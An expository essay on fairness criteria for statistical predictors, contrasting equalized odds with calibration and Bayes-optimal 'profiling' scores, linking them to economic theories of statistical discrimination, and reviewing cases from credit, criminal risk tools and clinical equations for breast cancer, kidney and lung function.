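# Accurate Prediction from Protected Attributes, Profiling and the Conflict with Equalized Odds

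## Scores, groups and the question of profiling

Banks, insurers, employers and courts use statistical predictors to forecast what a person will do, and often use the forecast to decide how to treat that person. Suppose a bank is considering a loan application. Among past borrowers with the same income, debts and payment history as the applicant, 84 in 100 repaid if they came from one ethnic group and 76 in 100 if they came from another. The bank lends only where it expects at least 80 in 100 to repay. If it ignores ethnicity, applicants from both groups with this financial record get the same forecast and the same decision. If it takes ethnicity into account, its forecasts improve, and it lends to those from the first group and rejects those from the second.

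In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used the word "profiling", with some hesitation, for a predictor like the bank's. They also proposed a test, equalized odds, which such a predictor fails. The test compares a predictor's errors across groups, so it needs a few definitions first.

### The parts of a prediction

The target, Y, is the outcome the bank wants to forecast. Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if the applicant defaults. The features, X, are the facts in the file, such as income and payment history. The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic such as race or sex, and law or morality restricts treating people differently because of it. A blind predictor is one that does not receive A as an input. It may still receive proxies, which are features or combinations of features that carry information about A and can substitute for A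 in the prediction.

Most predictors produce a score, R, a number that ranks people by their predicted chance of the target. A threshold, t, turns the score into a decision. The prediction, Ŷ, is 1 when R is above t and 0 otherwise. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when 80 in 100 repay, so it sets t at 0.8.

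The most accurate score, R*, is the probability of the target given everything the bank knows about the applicant, including A where the bank has it:

R* = Pr{Y = 1 | X, A}

In the opening example, R* is 0.84 for an applicant from one group and 0.76 for one from the other. Textbooks call this score Bayes optimal. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning (2023), compares it to a lookup table that lists how often the outcome is positive for each combination of features. No bank has the complete table, because there are far more possible combinations than past borrowers. R* is still useful as an ideal, because any problem it has can't be blamed on scarce data or a poor model. Predictions based on R* are still sometimes wrong, since 16 in 100 applicants who score 0.84 will default.

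All of this assumes that the decision has no influence on the outcome, as Barocas and colleagues state explicitly. Lending does not quite fit this assumption, since the terms of a loan can affect whether the borrower manages to repay.

### Counting the errors

The table below gives invented counts for 400 applicants from each of two groups, a and b. It includes the outcomes of applicants the bank refused, which a real bank seldom learns. The score takes only two values, 0.9 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.8.

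| | Group a, repay | Group a, default | Group b, repay | Group b, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9 (loan) | 270 | 30 | 180 | 20 |
| Score 0.3 (no loan) | 30 | 70 | 60 | 140 |
| All applicants | 300 | 100 | 240 | 160 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the target is 1. The base rate is 75% in group a (300 of 400) and 60% in group b (240 of 400).

The true positive rate is the share of people with Y = 1 whom the predictor labels positive. In group a, 270 of the 300 people who would repay get loans, or 90%. In group b, 180 of 240 do, or 75%. The false negative rate is the remaining share, so 10% of good borrowers in group a and 25% in group b go without a loan. The false positive rate is the share of people with Y = 0 whom the predictor labels positive, here the defaulters who get loans. It is 30% in group a (30 of 100) and 12.5% in group b (20 of 160). Good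 borrowers therefore fare worse in group b than in group a, and so do bad ones if a loan that ends in default counts as a benefit.

Real credit scores can show the same pattern. Hardt and colleagues examined a sample of 301,536 scores from 2003. They found that under a single cut-off of 620, which is common for prime-rate loans, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default.

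The false positive rate divides the people wrongly predicted to have a trait by everyone whose Y is 0, whatever the prediction was, but even reputable texts get this wrong. A passage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides by everyone predicted to have the trait, which gives the false discovery rate. In the table, that rate is 10% in both groups (30 of 300 in group a and 20 of 200 in group b), so a reader who followed the passage would see no difference between groups whose false positive rates are 30% and 12.5%. Barocas and colleagues define the false positive rate correctly, but their credit example describes it as a prediction of bad performance for someone who performs well, which corresponds to the false negative rate.

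The coding of the target can also cause confusion. Hardt and colleagues describe Y as default in their introduction but later use Y = 1 to mean not defaulting. When Y = 1 means repayment, a false negative is a person wrongly predicted to default, who may be denied a loan as a result. In criminal justice, Y = 1 usually means a new offence or arrest, so a false positive is a person wrongly marked as dangerous. The best-known dispute in the field was over false positives of this kind. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk tool that many US states and localities use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

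### Four ways to compare groups

A predictor satisfies equalized odds when its true positive rate is the same in every group and its false positive rate is too:

Pr{Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b}, for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds, which textbooks also call separation, requires the prediction to be independent of A once Y is fixed. Then, among people who will repay, knowing someone's group does not help predict whether they got a loan, and the same is true among people who will default. The condition applies to scores as well as decisions. If a score satisfies it, so does every decision made by applying a single threshold to that score. The bank in the table violates the condition among both repayers and defaulters.

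Equal opportunity keeps only the half of the condition that concerns true positives:

Pr{Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b}

Equal opportunity requires only that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The bank fails this test too, because it approves 90% of these applicants in one group and 75% in the other.

Demographic parity leaves the target out altogether. It holds when every group receives positive decisions at the same rate:

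Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = a} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = b}

The bank lends to 300 of 400 applicants in group a (75%) and to 200 of 400 in group b (50%), so it fails again.

Calibration within groups is a property of the score. It holds when people with the same score have the same chance of the target whatever their group, and that chance equals the score:

Pr{Y = 1 | R = r, A = a} = r, for every score r and every group a

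The bank's scores are calibrated in both groups. Of the people who score 0.9, 270 of 300 repay in group a and 180 of 200 in group b, which is 90% in each. Of those who score 0.3, 30% repay in each group. Sufficiency, a slightly weaker condition, requires people with the same score to have the same chance of repaying in both groups, but that chance need not equal the score. Barocas and colleagues show that scores that satisfy sufficiency can be made calibrated just by relabelling them.

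The case for calibration is that without it, the same score would mean different things for people in different groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that a judge or loan officer who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, relied on calibration in its reply to ProPublica. Both sides could be right about the numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a calibrated score can have equally balanced errors in two groups only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

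Three of the four criteria take the target variable as given. If the record of who "repaid" or "reoffended" results from unfair treatment, equal error rates measured against that record do not remove the unfairness. Barocas and colleagues accept this objection but add that it applies just as much to training a predictor on such a record.

### Why Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds

Researchers on educational and employment testing worked out several comparisons like these in the 1960s and 1970s, and a review of test fairness for the US Federal Aviation Administration discussed equal true and false positive rates in 1978. Computer scientists rediscovered them much later. Hardt and colleagues gave equalized odds and equal opportunity their present names in 2016, and Zafar and colleagues independently proposed the same criteria under other names.

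Hardt and colleagues wanted a better remedy than the two usual ones, removing the protected attribute and requiring demographic parity. They wrote that removing the attribute does little when other features encode it, and they considered demographic parity "seriously flawed" for reasons Dwork and colleagues had given in 2012.

Part of their complaint was that parity does not ensure fair treatment. In the table, the bank could choose 300 people in group a by their scores and 300 in group b at random. Its lending rates would be equal, but 270 of the borrowers from group a would repay, against about 180 of those from group b, and good applicants in group b would have been rejected at random. This can happen without ill will, since a bank with few past borrowers from group b may be unable to tell its good applicants from its bad ones. Barocas and colleagues add that the careless choice then gives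 the whole group a bad track record. They compare it to the "glass cliff", the tendency of struggling firms to appoint women and people of color as chief executives and to replace them with white men when results stay poor.

Hardt and colleagues also objected that demographic parity can rule out a perfectly accurate predictor. A bank that foresaw every outcome and lent to exactly those who would repay would make 300 loans in group a (75%) and 240 in group b (60%), which violates demographic parity. They thought one could hardly call such a predictor discriminatory. It satisfies equalized odds because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups. The same is true of any perfect predictor, whatever the base rates. They took this as a sign that their criterion aligns with the ordinary aim of building accurate predictors.

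Hardt and colleagues also argued from incentives. A lender that only maximises profit may decide that predicting well for a small group isn't worth the effort, which hurts the good borrowers in that group. If the lender has to equalize error rates, poor predictions for one group worsen its results for every group, so the lender bears the cost. They preferred this because the lender, unlike the applicant, can collect better data or find features that bear on repayment directly instead of through group membership. The argument holds only if better features exist and the lender can afford them.

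An auditor can check equalized odds using only the predictions, outcomes and group labels. This is useful in practice because many companies keep their scoring methods secret, so outsiders often have no other information.

The remark about profiling comes from an example later in the paper. In it, an applicant's financial activity is related to their group only through repayment. Among people who will repay, financial activity looks the same in every group, and the same is true among people who will default. A score that uses only financial activity therefore satisfies equalized odds, and here it is the best score that does, the corrected score R̃. But the groups repay at different rates, so a lender can predict better by also using the group itself, or a stand-in for it such as the languages an applicant speaks at home. The resulting score, R*, is the most accurate, but it fails equalized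 odds, and Hardt and colleagues wrote that it "in a sense seems to be 'profiling'".

In the narrow sense, profiling means judging an individual by statistics about a protected group. Economists use a more neutral term, statistical discrimination, for treating people differently because of accurate statistics about their group, without prejudice or error. Hardt and colleagues did not define profiling, and they hedged the word twice and put it in quotation marks. They linked this critical term to two mathematical facts about R*, that it depends on the group and that its error rates are unequal. Those facts alone do not justify the criticism. In their conclusion, they wrote that passing their test does not conclusively prove fairness and that failing it is not meant as proof of unfairness, only as a reason to look more closely.

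## How the most accurate score comes to depend on group membership

The most accurate score can depend on a person's group even if nobody instructs the predictor to use it. This happens whenever knowing the group would change the forecast for someone whose file the bank has already read. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

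### The base rate as a starting point

The rule is easiest to follow in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 75 in 100 people repay, the odds of repayment are 75 to 25, or 3. For a person in group a with other features x, the rule is

odds of repaying, given x and a = odds of repaying in group a × Pr{X = x | Y = 1, A = a} / Pr{X = x | Y = 0, A = a}

The odds in group a come from the base rate alone. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common this record is among the group's repayers and among its defaulters. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

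log-odds of R* = log-odds of the group's base rate + log of the likelihood ratio

Everyone starts from their group's base rate, and their own record moves them up or down from there.

The two groups of invented applicants in the earlier table have base rates of 75% and 60%, so their starting odds of repayment are 3 and 1.5. Suppose one applicant from each group has the same record, and that record is twice as common among repayers as among defaulters. Their odds double to 6 and 3, or chances of 86% and 75%. A bank with a threshold of 80% accepts the first and rejects the second, though their files are identical. If the record were ten times as common among repayers, the chances would be 97% and 94%, and both would get the loan. Group membership changes the score in both cases, but it changes the decision only for applicants whose own records leave them near the threshold.

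Group membership can also affect the score through the likelihood ratio, when the same record means different things in different groups. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, give an example in which half the men and half the women applying for a job are qualified, so the base rates are equal. Among men, 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified pass the employer's test. Among women, the figures are 60% and 40%. A man who passes therefore has an 80% chance of being qualified, while a woman who passes has only a 60% chance. An employer who loses twice as much on a bad hire as it gains on a good one will hire only applicants with at least a two-thirds chance of being qualified. It hires every man who passes and no women, because the test is less accurate for women.

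### When group membership adds nothing

A drops out of R* exactly when Y is independent of A given the other features:

Pr{Y = 1 | X = x, A = a} = Pr{Y = 1 | X = x, A = b}, for every record x found in both groups

Group membership adds nothing to a prediction if, for the same evidence, the log-odds of the base rate and the log-likelihood ratio add up to the same total in both groups. If the base rates differ, the likelihood ratios must differ by just enough to cancel the gap. For example, if repayment depends only on wealth and the bank knows each applicant's wealth, group membership adds nothing, however far apart the base rates are.

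Evidence that satisfies equalized odds can't produce this cancellation, because its likelihood ratio is the same in every group. The score then reflects the full gap between base rates, unless the record determines the outcome with certainty. A lender that collects only such evidence, which Hardt, Price and Srebro thought intuitively fair, can therefore improve its forecasts by adding group membership whenever base rates differ.

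Once the lender has computed R*, by contrast, A never adds anything, because R* already contains all the predictive information in group membership. This property is called sufficiency. Hardt and colleagues interpret it as a sign that a score has made full use of the protected attribute, though it can look like a guarantee that the group played no part. Trained models can come close to sufficiency without a fairness constraint. In *Classification*, Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model this way to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida, and its scores were nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

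### Scenario I

In Hardt and colleagues' Scenario I, the example behind the remark about profiling, the target Y is +1 for the good outcome, here repaying, and −1 for the bad one. Group membership, A, is also +1 or −1, with equal probability. The base rate of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88.1%, in group +1 and 11.9% in group −1. The applicant's financial record, X2, equals Y plus normally distributed random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so in both groups repayers' records cluster around +1 and defaulters' records around −1.

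The starting log-odds are log(0.881/0.119) = 2 in group +1 and −2 in group −1, which is 2A in both cases. The likelihood ratio compares the heights of two bell curves at the applicant's record, one centred on +1 and the other on −1:

exp(−(x2 − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x2 + 1)²/2) = exp(2·x2)

Its logarithm is 2·x2. Adding the two parts gives

log-odds of repaying = 2A + 2·X2 = 2(A + X2)

The chance of repaying depends only on A + X2 and rises with it, so ranking people by A + X2 is the same as ranking them by probability. Hardt and colleagues accordingly write R* = A + X2. (Their printed proof has twice the correct constant in the exponent, but this doesn't affect the ranking.) The formula gives the following chances of repayment for three records:

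| Record | Group +1 | Group −1 | Group unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2 = −1, the defaulters' average | 50% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| X2 = 0, neutral | 88.1% | 11.9% | 50% |
| X2 = +1, the repayers' average | 98.2% | 50% | 88.1% |

A record of 0 is equally common among repayers and defaulters, so an applicant with that record has their group's base rate as their chance of repaying, which is 88% in group +1 and 12% in group −1. An applicant from group −1 whose record is average for a repayer gets a score of 50%, the same as an applicant from group +1 whose record is average for a defaulter. Belonging to group +1 instead of group −1 raises the score as much as two extra points of record, the full distance between the average defaulter and the average repayer.

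Suppose the lender considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so it predicts repayment whenever its chance is above 50%. Using R*, the lender requires a record above −1 from members of group +1 and above +1 from members of group −1. The next table compares this lender with two others that have less information.

| What the lender uses | Accuracy | Mistakes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Group and record | 92.0% | 80 |
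| Group alone | 88.1% | 119 |
| Record alone | 84.1% | 159 |

A lender that approved everyone in group +1 and refused everyone in group −1, without looking at any records, would make fewer mistakes than one that studied every record and ignored the groups. It would misjudge 119 people, all of whom had a different outcome from most of their group. Someone in group −1 who would repay a loan could do nothing to get one from this lender, because it would never look at their record. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a lender has judged people on their own conduct.

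The result depends on how far apart the base rates are. With the same kind of record but base rates of 75% and 60%, a lender that knew only the group would predict repayment for everyone and be right 67.5% of the time. A lender that combined the record with the overall base rate would be right 85.6% of the time, and adding the group would raise this only to 86.0%.

The lender doesn't need to know A to get the score R*. In the numerical version, a stand-in for the group, such as the languages spoken at home, is a feature X1 that equals A for everyone. X1 + X2 therefore gives every applicant the same score as A + X2, so deleting the group from the lender's files while keeping the language doesn't change the scores. Even if the language matched the group for only nine people in ten, applicants with a neutral record would still have chances of 80% or 20%, depending on the language.

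### Phelps and the cost of finding out

Economists described the same mechanism in hiring decades earlier. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) begins with a traveller in a strange town who never eats at the hotel. The traveller will sometimes miss a better meal, but the rule is rational if the hotel is worse at least half the time and finding out about restaurants costs enough. Phelps argued that a profit-maximising employer will likewise discriminate against Black or female applicants if he believes they are less qualified on average and information about individuals is too expensive. He uses skin colour or sex as a substitute for data he didn't collect. Gary Becker's theory, the leading one until then, attributed discrimination to racial distaste, while Phelps's applies to employers who have no such distaste.

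In Phelps's model the employer sees a test score, which equals the applicant's true qualification plus a random error. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, write the employer's best forecast as a weighted average:

forecast = w × test score + (1 − w) × group average, with w = σ² / (σ² + σε²)

Here σ² is the variance of qualifications within the group and σε² is the variance of the test's error. With a precise test, w is close to 1 and group membership hardly affects the forecast. With a very noisy test, each applicant's forecast is close to their group's average. Suppose the two groups average 60 and 50, and σ² equals σε², so w is one half. Two applicants who both score 70, one from each group, then get forecasts of 65 and 60. As in Scenario I, the forecast relies more on the group when the individual evidence is weaker.

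At some scores, applicants from the group with the lower average can get the higher forecast. Phelps showed that if Black applicants' qualifications vary more than white applicants', a high score is more believable from a Black applicant, and above some score the employer prefers a Black applicant to a white applicant with the same score. If instead the test is less reliable for Black applicants, their forecasts stay closer to their group's average, which hurts those with high scores and can help those with low ones.

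Phelps's employer acts on his beliefs about the groups, which may be inaccurate. Phelps thought they might come from experience with past workers or from prevailing beliefs about how prejudice disadvantages Black people and women as they grow up. R* uses the true base rates. An employer with a mistaken belief would reason in the same way but could not claim that his score was the most accurate.

If employers first judge workers by characteristics that are easy to see and learn about individuals later, then over time pay should depend less on education and more on abilities that were hard to observe at first. *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* tested this prediction on the wages, test scores and education of young American men, and also looked at race. The results supported statistical discrimination, but not the hypothesis that firms fully use the information they have.

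Economists have disagreed about whether to call this discrimination. Fang and Moro note that, on one definition, "economic discrimination" occurs only when two workers with the same expected productivity get different pay. Phelps's employer does not discriminate by this definition, because he pays everyone their expected productivity. But he may use the group average to form that expectation, which a rejected applicant would dispute. Phelps himself wrote that "discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical", and that social policy had just as much reason to counter it. The National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) lists "statistical profiling" as one of four types of discrimination, alongside intentional discrimination, subtle discrimination and practices embedded in an organisation's culture.

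### Arrow and base rates that sustain themselves

Phelps took the difference between the groups as given. *The Theory of Discrimination* (Arrow, 1971) developed a model in which employers' expectations can produce the difference. As Fang and Moro describe the model, employers can see a worker's race but must pay to find out whether the worker is skilled, and they hold a prior view of how common skill is in each group. Workers decide whether to acquire the skill, at a cost that varies from person to person but has the same distribution in both groups.

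A hypothetical example shows how employers' expectations can make two similar groups differ. Suppose a skilled worker is worth 20 to the firm, testing a worker costs 3, and unskilled work pays 10. If the firm expects 75% of a group to be skilled, it expects to spend 4 on tests for each skilled worker it finds, so it can pay that worker 16. If it expects only 50% to be skilled, it expects to spend 6 and can pay 14. Acquiring the skill therefore raises a worker's pay by 6 in the first group and by 4 in the second. Suppose also that in both groups 75% of people can acquire the skill for less than 6, and 50% can do so for less than 4. Then 75% of the first group and 50% of the second will find the skill worth acquiring. The employers' expectations come true in both groups, even though the groups began with the same abilities and costs.

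The employers' beliefs match the data. Skilled workers in the second group nevertheless earn less than equally skilled workers in the first, because a smaller share of the second group is skilled. That share is smaller because workers in the second group earn less from having the skill.

The original model has gaps. Fang and Moro observe that no unskilled worker would accept the skilled job, since it pays nothing to those who fail the test. Borjas and Goldberg objected that Arrow implicitly assumed a perfect test, which leaves out the possibility that tests predict productivity better for one group than another. In 1993 Coate and Loury published a version with an imperfect test and fixed wages. Their employer applies Bayes' rule, using the group's share of skilled workers as the starting probability, as the bank does with its base rates. The employer therefore demands higher test scores from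 the group with the smaller share of skilled workers, and this higher requirement can discourage members of that group from acquiring the skill. The model can also have more than one self-sustaining outcome for the same group, and a group in a worse one would gain if its workers and the employers could move together to a better one.

Employers use a base rate of this kind to make decisions, and those decisions partly determine the base rate. R* treats the base rate as fixed, so it can predict accurately and still help keep a group in its current position.

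### What "optimal" leaves out

R* is the best possible prediction of the outcome the lender records as Y, given the data in its files. This does not show whether the lender chose a good outcome to predict or good data to predict it from.

Changing the target can greatly change the forecast. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues examined, a score of 620 corresponds to an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on an individual new loan. In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) imagines a company that promotes the employees it expects to add most to profits. Its algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one is more likely to have children and the other to have elderly relatives to look after, which might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased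 because it maximises profits as intended. Kasy objects that this standard of fairness reflects the company's interests and ignores the welfare of the people it affects. Someone could accept profit as a legitimate aim for a company and still agree that meeting it does not show whether the employees were treated fairly.

Biased records can make group membership seem informative when it isn't. Suppose Y = 1 now means reoffending, and that among people with a certain file, 20% reoffend in both groups. If the police catch half of the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other, the recorded rates will be 10% and 5%. The most accurate score for arrest will then be twice as high for members of the first group as for members of the second with the same file, although a score for reoffending itself would not depend on group membership. Hardt and colleagues want people who know the field to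 scrutinise how the target is defined and recorded. Barocas and colleagues go further in *Classification*, writing that if people can't agree on an adequate target, it may be right to suspend the use of machine learning.

R* also uses only the information already in the file, though the lender could have asked for more. In Scenario I, suppose the lender could get a second record as informative as the first, with its own independent noise. Using both records without the group would give an accuracy of 92.1%, slightly better than the 92.0% from one record and the group. Adding the group as well would raise accuracy to 95.6%, so better evidence reduces the advantage of using the group but doesn't remove it. Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in better features and more data before correcting a score for unequal errors. But the lender has to pay for a second record, while it often learns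 the group for free. A lender that cares only about profit may therefore use the group even when a second record would work just as well.

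## What real predictors gain or lose when the attribute is included

In theory, adding the protected attribute never makes the most accurate score, R*, worse for any group. Real predictors only approximate R*, because they rely on limited samples, simple formulas and imperfect records, so researchers have to measure whether the attribute helps and which groups benefit.

When including the attribute helps prediction, the reason may be that the groups' base rates differ or that a feature is related to the outcome differently in each group. Including it may also help because doctors or officials record a feature less reliably for one group, even though the feature matters equally in both.

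### Sex and reoffending

Here Y = 1 means reoffending, so a high score counts against the person. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, compared men and women in Broward County, Florida, who had the same score from COMPAS, which ignores sex. Among people with a score of seven, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Across the range of scores, women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower.

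COMPAS is not calibrated within each sex. A judge who detained everyone with a score of six or more would detain women who scored seven and release men who scored five, although both were equally likely to reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a rule that took sex into account could detain fewer people, particularly women, and keep the public just as safe. This is because, in many jurisdictions, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, which its Supreme Court accepted in *State v. Loomis*.

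Adding sex also makes scores more accurate for men, but it raises them, including for men who would not reoffend. This is because a score that is right on average but overstates women's risk must understate men's. Some of the gap between men's and women's recorded reoffending could also come from policing, if the police catch a smaller share of the women who reoffend than of the men.

Corbett-Davies and Goel call decisions based on the sex-neutral score taste-based discrimination against women, using the term in Becker's original sense, which covers acting out of ignorance as well as prejudice. A judge who ignored sex on principle would probably reject the label, but women would still be detained unnecessarily. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023), an expanded version by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, argues more generally that rules limiting the effect of protected characteristics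 on decisions typically lead to policies that do worse on every aim than some other policy would.

### Breast cancer and the size of the gain

In medicine a high risk score often brings extra care, so members of a group can miss out on that care when a model understates their risk. One Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium model estimates a woman's risk of developing advanced breast cancer over six years, which helps doctors decide how often to screen her and whether to offer extra imaging. The model includes race and ethnicity, and advanced breast cancer is about twice as common among Black women as among white women.

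Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, compared the model with and without race and ethnicity, using data on 931,186 women aged 40 to 74. Among women screened every year, the model without race predicted 61% as many advanced cancers as occurred in Black women and 28% more than occurred in Asian women. With race included, the predicted and actual numbers matched in both groups. The shortfall for Black women is more informative than this match, which is weak evidence because a regression with a term for each group always reproduces the group totals in the data it was fitted to.

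Including race had a large effect on who would be offered extra care. The model with race rated 75.3% of the Black women who developed advanced cancer as intermediate or high risk, compared with 47.5% for the model without race. For Asian women, the share was lower with race (6.1%) than without it (16.7%). Kerlikowske and colleagues acknowledge that the more accurate model also has a downside for Black women. It rates 58.5% of all Black women as intermediate or high risk, compared with 24.1% without race, and most of them will never develop advanced cancer. Some would have false-positive tests and unnecessary biopsies.

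These changes barely affect the AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, so a developer who looked only at the AUC might conclude that race made no difference. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who develops the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. It was 0.682 with race and 0.677 without it, and among Black women alone it was slightly higher without race. Raising every Black woman's log-odds by the same amount does not change how Black women rank relative to each other, but it can move many of them above a threshold.

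### Kidney function and a marker that differs between groups

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, which is how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Studies had found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured filtration rate, so the standard 2009 equation, CKD-EPI, multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159. Including race helped because creatinine was related to the filtration rate differently in the two groups.

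In 2021 the equation's developers published a version without race. The Veterans Administration required race-free estimates from April 2022 and the US organ transplant network did so from July 2022, according to *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, an opinion paper that opposed the change. The table shows the median errors of three equations, in millilitres per minute adjusted for body size, among patients whose filtration rate doctors had measured directly.

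| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009: creatinine, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2021: creatinine, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021: creatinine and cystatin C, without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Removing race left an error of about the same size in the opposite direction for Black patients and increased the error for everyone else. A single formula for two groups with different creatinine levels has to be a compromise between them. Adding cystatin C, another blood marker, almost eliminated the median error for Black patients. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a review of the research, notes that teams disagree about how much accuracy the creatinine equation loses without race but agree that cystatin C is promising, since race did not affect the accuracy of equations based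 on it.

Small errors can still move many people across the cut-offs that define kidney disease stages. According to *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications*, switching from the 2009 equation to the 2021 one changed the stage of more than 5 million US adults. The share with a filtration rate below 60, a common marker of disease, rose from 7.1% to 9.9% among Black adults and fell from 7.5% to 5.9% among others. McKnight's, a trade publication, reported that about 1 million people moved to a more severe stage, all of them Black, and 4.5 million to a milder one, none of them Black.

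In *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* (2024), Oliver, Nee and colleagues applied both equations to about 1.5 million adults in the US Military Health System. Healio's *Race-free eGFR equations may reclassify Black adults into more advanced CKD stages* (2024) reports that, among patients with stage 3 to 5 disease, the race-free equation reclassified 45.8% of Black adults to a more advanced stage and 44% of a comparison group of other patients to a milder one. *When equations disagree* (2025) describes a cohort in which up to 29% of patients no longer met the criteria for chronic kidney disease once the 2021 equation replaced the older one. The paper warns that this may delay diagnosis and referral to a specialist.

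It is harder to say who gained. A lower estimate of kidney function can bring a Black patient earlier diagnosis and treatment, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug. If the patient's kidneys work better than the estimate suggests, a reduced dose may be too low. Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing* estimated that 222,000 Black adults might need lower doses or have to avoid certain drugs. About 1.47 million other adults might no longer need such adjustments.

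### Family history and unreliable records

A family history of colorectal cancer usually means a higher risk of the disease. But a medical record may show no family history because nobody in the family had the disease, because the patient doesn't know, or because nobody asked. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied what happens when unrecorded family history is more common in one group. Their data covered 77,836 Black and white adults in the southeastern United States, followed for ten years.

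Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%), although a slightly higher proportion of them developed it. They were also more likely to say they did not know their family history. A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer among white participants, but with no measurable difference among Black participants.

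Zink and colleagues then compared two predictors. The race-blind one raised the predicted odds by 26% for anyone who reported a family history, which was too little for white participants and too much for Black participants. The race-adjusted one could weight family history differently in each group. It could also give Black participants without a reported family history a higher risk than similar white participants, because the lack of a report was weaker evidence of low risk in their case.

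The AUC again rose only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613. But the race-blind predictor had underestimated Black participants' risk, and correcting this changed who would be screened first. Black participants, who made up 69.1% of the sample, went from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk.

The evidence that poor records caused the difference is indirect. Zink and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for education, income and insurance, and after recoding the uncertain answers, but they accept that other causes may have contributed. The true predictors of the disease might also differ by race. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race and neighbourhood socioeconomic* fitted separate models for African American and European American patients, which shared only two predictors, age and years of smoking. Family history appeared in the European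 American model and diabetes in the African American one. This is weak evidence, since automatic selection can choose different predictors in two samples by chance.

A predictor learns to give family history less weight in a group whether the history is badly recorded there or truly matters less. A hospital needs to know which is the case, because asking better questions would fix only the recording problem. Zink and colleagues present race adjustment as a way to cope with existing data, and want medicine to collect better data.

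### Lung function and the choice of what is normal

Lung tests use race in another way. The machine directly measures how much air a patient can breathe out, and equations predict how much a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height could breathe out. Doctors consider a result abnormal if it would fall among the lowest 5% of healthy people.

In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative published equations that also included race. Healthy Black people in its data had lower lung function on average than white people of the same age, sex and height, so the equations predicted lower values for Black patients. The same test result could be classed as normal for a Black patient and abnormal for a white one. The group's newer equations, GLI Global, leave race out.

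Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023), in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, applied both sets of equations to tests from 8,431 patients at one US medical centre. The diagnosis or its severity changed for 820 Black patients (30.1%) and 1,355 white patients (23.7%). Severity increased for 621 Black patients and ten white patients, and decreased for seven Black patients and 1,100 white patients. The share of Black patients with restrictive impairment, in which the lungs hold too little air, rose from 26.8% to 37.5%, while the white share fell from 22.6% to 18.0%. In 2026, *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reported changes in the same direction at a clinic serving a diverse population, where fewer Black patients and more white and Hispanic patients had a normal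 result.

A diagnosis can bring treatment or compensation, but it can also disqualify someone from a job. Across the United States, the change could increase disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion a year and reduce payments to white veterans by about $0.5 billion. It could also disqualify about 750,000 Black adults from firefighting.

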